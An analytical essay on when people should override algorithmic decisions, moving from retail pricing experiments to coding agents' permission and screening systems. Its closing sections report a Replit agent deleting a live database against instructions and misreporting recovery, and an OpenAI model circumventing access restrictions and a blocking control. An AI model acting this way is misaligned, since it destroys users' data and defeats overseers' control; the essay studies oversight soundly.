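*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of this kind. The software flagged products for removal from certain stores, but the merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them there. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average.

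However, the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide to demand for a part that fits a new car model, but a merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road. Past sales are a better guide for mature and declining products, and the merchants seem to have held on to these for too long. The gain on a growing product was typically about three times the loss on a mature or declining one, but so few products were growing that the merchants lost money overall.

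Five years later, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reported the opposite result from a spare-parts chain. The chain's software used demand forecasts to decide which stores should stock each product. Merchants could change the forecasts but not the decisions. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the software alone.

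Adjusting the forecast may be the better form of override, because merchants contribute what they know about demand and the software still does the cost calculations. But people can change a forecast just to get the decision they want, as the airline analysts did when they inflated demand to raise fares. The form of the override may also not explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because the first tested only refusals to drop a product, while the second included adding products to stores.

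### Why Zara's managers rejected the advice

In *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, Caro and Gallien (2011) describe the pricing software they designed with Zara and tested in Belgium and Ireland. The 2008 pilot raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software in other countries but left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country. Zara expected these managers to follow the software's advice because it rewarded them in proportion to revenue.

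In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where the company owned its shops accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. When managers rejected a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace this to an old habit. Before Zara had the software, managers cut a price when the stock would outlast the clearance period at the current rate of sales, and they continued to think this way afterwards. In Zara's own shops, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject the advice for each extra week that the stock would last.

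A shop can make less money by selling all its stock than by leaving some unsold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has 100 coats and leftovers are worthless. It would take €2,800 by selling 70 coats at €40 each, but only €2,500 by selling all 100 at €25. A manager who sees selling everything as success will choose €25, and the shop will take €300 less.

Workload also affected whether managers followed the advice. They had also been in the habit of merging groups of products at one price, which left them fewer prices to set. Each additional price group made managers in Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject the advice and those in the franchises 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for the franchises is weaker. Busy managers may therefore fall back on a habit or leave the decision to the software, without reviewing the advice in either case.

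Zara tried to increase acceptance of the system's advice by changing what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it began to show them their clearance revenue as a share of the stock's original value, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Acceptance in the franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own shops. It rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the advice least and fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

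The study measured how often managers followed the software, not how much each rejection cost. It assumes that the software's prices maximise revenue, and Caro helped to design the software. The pilot supports this assumption, and Zara's clearance results improved as acceptance rose, but other things also changed between 2010 and 2013. Acceptance is a weak measure here for the same reason it was with rents: a manager who accepts a price may already have had it in mind.

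### Telling information from habit

*Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) describes supermarket managers who were reacting to something their software ignored, unlike Zara's managers, who were reacting to stock levels that the software already took into account. The researchers examined 19,417 product-store combinations across five shops and found that managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. How much they did this depended on factors such as shelf space and case size relative to average sales.

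The software was designed to minimise costs, but it left out the work of unpacking and shelving goods and the extra sales that a better-stocked shelf might bring. The researchers concluded that the managers added value, although they inferred this from ordering patterns and didn't run an experiment that measured profit.

One way to separate the two kinds of override is therefore to check whether they vary with facts that the software lacks. The form of an override is much less informative. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. It suggests behavioural biases as the reason, but a manager avoiding a delivery on a busy day could leave much the same order records as a biased one. Managers can also use private information for their own benefit, for example by moving a delivery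 to somebody else's shift.

Once a firm understands what its managers add, it can often build that into the software. Van Donselaar and colleagues built a method that imitated the managers' changes. It spread the shelf work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* took a similar approach at a company that sells to other businesses, modelling each salesperson from past pricing decisions. According to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, the model's recommendations raised profit in a field experiment. Such a model can outperform the person it imitates because it applies the same judgement every time.

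These results seem to favour removing overrides, but only after the firm has learned from them. If the supermarket had never let managers change orders, there would have been no changes to imitate, and the software would have continued to leave out the shelf work. Without overrides, the same would happen with any other cost omitted in future.

Private information doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a formula for forecast errors. If e is the software's error and a is the merchant's adjustment, the new error is e + a, and

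Var(e + a) = Var(e) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(e, a)

The variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Cov(e, a), the covariance between the forecast error e and the merchants' adjustment a, is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Leaving aside any constant bias, the adjustments help only if Cov(e, a) is below −½Var(a).

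Suppose the software's errors have a variance of 100 and the merchant's adjustments have a variance of 36. If the adjustments are habit, unrelated to the errors, the variance of the adjusted forecast's errors rises to 136. If their correlation with the software's errors is −0.5, it falls to 76. At a correlation of −0.2 it rises to 112, so the merchant makes the forecast worse despite knowing something useful. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, so they knew enough to reduce it by 1,769 overall.

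### Letting people change only some decisions

The merchants in that experiment changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, whether the products earned a lot or very little. But the fifth of products with the highest gross margins (profit per unit times units sold) produced 97% of the net benefit, and the changes lost money on some groups of low-margin products.

By the study's figures, letting merchants adjust only the top 30% of products would have produced about 7% more net benefit than letting them adjust everything, because it would have avoided most of the harmful changes. The retailer could apply this rule in advance, since it ranks products by the previous year's margins. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the 30% cut-off comes from the same data as the estimated benefit.

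Huelden and colleagues tested a different rule at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount, then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The prices take effect unless a category manager overrides them. The manager can only increase a discount, and must apply the same discount in every country.

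In the first experiment, Zalando used its software to predict how each override would affect the profit margin. From the half with the worst predicted effects, it blocked a random selection for 15 days. Blocking raised profit on the affected products by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because the products were earning little, and some groups of them would have made a loss.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked every override in the test group. Revenue from the affected products fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit overall. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though the second result was not statistically significant.

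A firm could therefore do better by blocking the overrides that its software expects to do badly and allowing the others. But two weeks is too short to show what Zalando eventually earned on the stock still unsold by then, and three of the study's four authors worked for the company. The rule also saves no labour, because a manager has to propose an override before the software can assess it. Using margin to choose which products merchants review does save labour, because they never look at the rest.

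Huelden and colleagues suggest that some of the good overrides worked because managers could exceed the limits on the software. Zalando limits how far its software can change a price in one week, so that a bad forecast can't cause a sudden large cut. A manager who knows that a fashion has ended can reasonably make that cut, so tight limits on an optimiser can make human overrides more valuable.

A weakness of Zalando's rule is that it evaluates an override using the same forecast the manager is disputing. If the software still forecasts full-price sales for a jacket after it has gone out of fashion, a manager's discount will look like a waste of money, and the rule may block it. The predictions were good enough on average, but they are least reliable when the forecast is badly wrong, which is also when the firm most needs somebody to correct it.

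### Rare errors that an average can miss

An experiment's results include the cost of a rare, expensive mistake only if the mistake happens during the experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention one such mistake, in which automatic pricing set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retailer would gain $60,000 a year by removing overrides. Its software makes a mistake that would cost $3 million once every 20 years on average, and managers who can override it would stop half of these mistakes. The overrides then save an average of $75,000 a year, which is more than the $60,000 gained by removing them, so the retailer should keep them. But there is about a 95% chance that no such mistake would occur during a one-year experiment, so the experiment would probably lead the retailer to remove the overrides.

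Nobody knows how often shop managers would stop a mistake of this kind. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a study of a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff were more likely to override the software when it was wrong. That is encouraging, but the staff could still have missed many errors. They also spend longer on each case than a manager can spend on each of several hundred prices.

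A retailer can prevent a penny sale by setting a minimum price, without letting people change every price, and managers who can't change single recommendations could still have a kill switch. It is harder to make sure that somebody is watching. In the 2020 experiment, merchants still made the decisions for most stores, and in Zalando's first experiment, managers didn't know that the company was blocking some of their overrides. Both groups therefore still had a reason to look at the software's choices, and might have noticed a fault that affected the whole range. If a retailer removed overrides everywhere, its merchants would lose that reason, and the 5.77% doesn't include any losses from their inattention.

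## Coding assistants: from suggested code to unattended work

Zara's managers rejected roughly half of the prices their software recommended. By comparison, users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, reject only 3% of the actions it asks permission to take, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users for permission by default on three of its subscription plans and had a second model check most risky actions instead.

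### An optimiser only in training

Claude Code and its rival Codex, from OpenAI, are coding agents. Each is a language model, which generates text, connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. A coding agent isn't an optimiser in the strict sense, because it doesn't score possible actions against a stated cost at each step. It draws its next action from a set of probabilities:

a ~ π_θ(a | s)

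Here s is the text so far, including the user's instructions and the results of earlier commands, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The optimisation happens earlier, in the reinforcement learning stage of training. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, gives each attempt a score R (for example, by testing whether the finished program works), and adjusts θ to increase the average score, E[R].

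The model therefore learns to act in ways that tended to complete tasks, but it has no explicit list of permitted actions. A cooling controller, by contrast, removes forbidden actions from A(s) before it chooses. If a user tells a coding agent not to touch a database, that instruction only becomes part of s, which makes the forbidden action less likely but still possible.

### From one line to a whole session

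Programmers have handed over their work to these tools in stages:

| Stage | What the person does | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested lines | Accepts or ignores each suggestion | 4 |
| Proposed edits | Approves each change to a file | 5 |
| Commands | Approves each command before it runs | 5 |
| Unattended session | Sets the task, can interrupt, and checks the result | 7 or above |

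Running commands is riskier than editing files. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo a bad edit, but a command can delete data or publish something confidential.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people move towards the last stage. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

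Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures may also partly reflect which users keep using the tool, since people who distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

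The median turn of unaided work lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of their actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take an average of four irreversible actions in every 500. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved.

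All these figures come from Anthropic, which earns more when people use its agents more. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

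However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, an attentive reviewer will approve 97% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode for Codex, introduced by OpenAI in April 2026, in which a separate agent reviews requests for approval. That agent approves about 99% of them, and fatigue can't be the reason because the agent is software.

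The approval rate therefore says little about q, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action. Anthropic measured q more directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.) Anthropic's screening model judged the same commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
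|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the model caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so human approval would have added almost nothing to the model's screening. In the notation of the opening section, q was 0.136 and k, the share that other safeguards catch after a handover, was 0.89. On those figures, handing over approval reduces both harm and labour.

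The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, so a programmer protecting a company's live database might do much better. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read them least.

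Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the screening model checks. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because people can review and undo them later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the screening model unless a narrow rule already allows them.

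The screening model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate check scans those contents before the agent reads them.

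In Anthropic's early tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real work. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

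When dangerous actions are rare, most blocked actions can be harmless even if the rate of false alarms is low. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the screening would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore doesn't end the session after a block. The agent looks for another way to do the task, and a person takes over the approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

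Anthropic launched this "auto mode" as a trial in March and recommended using it in isolated environments, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. The company's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

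The strongest argument for the new default is that many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Screening adds a check for these users, but it may remove a better one for somebody who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

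A screening model can also misjudge, so it is not a hard limit. Codex combines its reviewer with a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the agent starts without network access and can typically change only the current project. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, automated review leaves these limits in place and changes only who reviews requests to exceed them.

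### Whether agents save time

Approval prompts delay work by more than the time it takes to read them, because the agent does nothing while it waits for an absent user. Without the prompts, it can work for longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so the difference may be partly because busier programmers were more likely to do so.

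Randomised trials leave more doubt about how much time AI saves. METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, ran one in early 2025. The abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

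METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Their reluctance shows how much they have come to rely on these tools, but not how much time the tools save, since METR has found developers' own estimates of that unreliable.

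*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use hadn't changed, and estimated that the tools multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI, so this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. Two other methods gave smaller effects that weren't clearly distinguishable from zero, although the researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

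The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had none, compared with about 99 of the 310 afterwards.

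The proportion of changes that the company later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That measure wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Nobody at the company reviewed about a third of the changes, which makes Anthropic's decision to leave project edits unscreened look less safe, because that decision relies on somebody being able to review the edits later.

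Automated review doesn't seem to have solved the problem elsewhere. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Half of the developers who answered a question about learning said code review had become less useful for picking up new approaches, while 28% disagreed. If the first group is right, reviewers are losing some of the practice that Bainbridge thought supervisors needed.

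A coding agent may save time for the author of a pull request while adding work for the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, most respondents reported more pull requests and a problem with low-effort, AI-written ones from newcomers. Authors who count only their own time will therefore overestimate how much time the agent saves. Newman and colleagues suggest making authors work through an AI review before submitting, which moves some of the checking back to them.

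### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building a product with an agent from the programming platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the Japanese trade publication @IT reported in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* that he had told the agent 11 times not to make any.

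Repeating the instruction couldn't guarantee that the agent would comply, because it still had access to the database. In the terms used earlier, Lemkin had changed s but not A(s). Like the Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings, the agent could carry on because no separate control blocked the action.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune's account contradicts this. The agent also claimed that it had "panicked", but this explanation is generated text, not a record of what caused the deletion, and deserves no more trust than the false claim about recovery. After an accident, users need a way to check the damage without relying on the agent.

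Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools, and add a mode in which the agent only plans, which returns it to an advisory role. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures, because an agent working on a test copy can't reach the live data however it interprets its instructions. According to NDTV, Masad also said that users could already restore a backup with one click, so better information might have spared Lemkin much of the alarm.

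### OpenAI's long-running model

An agent that works for hours can also get past controls that judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test in which a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules called for a public post. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

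OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The harm was small, but OpenAI couldn't make the information private again.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a control blocked the attempt, it looked for a way around the control. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. The opening section noted the same weakness in limits on single decisions.

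Persistence also makes an imperfect check less effective. If a screening model misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in its early tests, an agent that tries three different ways to reach the same forbidden result has a 43% chance of getting at least one past the check, assuming the misses are independent. A monitor that reviews all three attempts together can detect what they have in common.

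OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue.

When OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind, so the test is weaker evidence about kinds of failure it hasn't seen yet. The company then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.
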